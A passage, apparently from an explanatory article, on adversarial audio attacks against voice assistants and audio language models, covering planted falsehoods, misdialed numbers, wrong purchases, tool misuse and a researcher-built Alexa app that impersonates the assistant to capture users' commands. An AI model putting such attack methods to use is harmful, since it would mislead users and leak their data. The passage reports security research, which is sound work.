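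An untargeted attack can also produce false information, but the attacker can't choose the error. Spreading a particular falsehood takes a targeted attack, and Chen and colleagues found that two models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes corrected the planted claim later in their responses. But if an agent has long-term memory, Wang, Kang and colleagues warn, false or wrongly attributed information can persist there and affect later conversations, even without the recording.

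Actions vary in how much precision they need. The Echo failed to call the right number in 4 of 15 attempts because it misheard some of the digits. The numbers had 14 digits, including the prefix. If the Echo recognised each digit independently with 97.8% accuracy, it would get the whole number right only 73% of the time:

$$0.978^{14} \approx 0.73$$

A purchase required less accuracy. In one of the five attempts, the Echo misunderstood the product and put a different one in the basket, but the order still went through. Untargeted noise could also cause a wrong order by garbling a genuine request, though the attacker would gain little from it. For computed sounds, Chen and colleagues found that adding randomness to the model's choice of words reduced tool misuse faster than other misbehaviour, because tool calls must follow a strict format.

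Stealing data generally requires the most control, since one wrong character in an email address sends the data somewhere else. But a single successful command can let an attacker keep collecting data. Esposito and colleagues built an Alexa app that impersonated the assistant and could be opened with a voice command. The researchers opened it before the household participants began talking to the Echo, and it captured all 41 of their commands. All the participants noticed slow or wrong replies, but only one restarted the device. The owner can cancel a false order or correct a calendar, but can't undo the disclosure of a location or conversation to a stranger.
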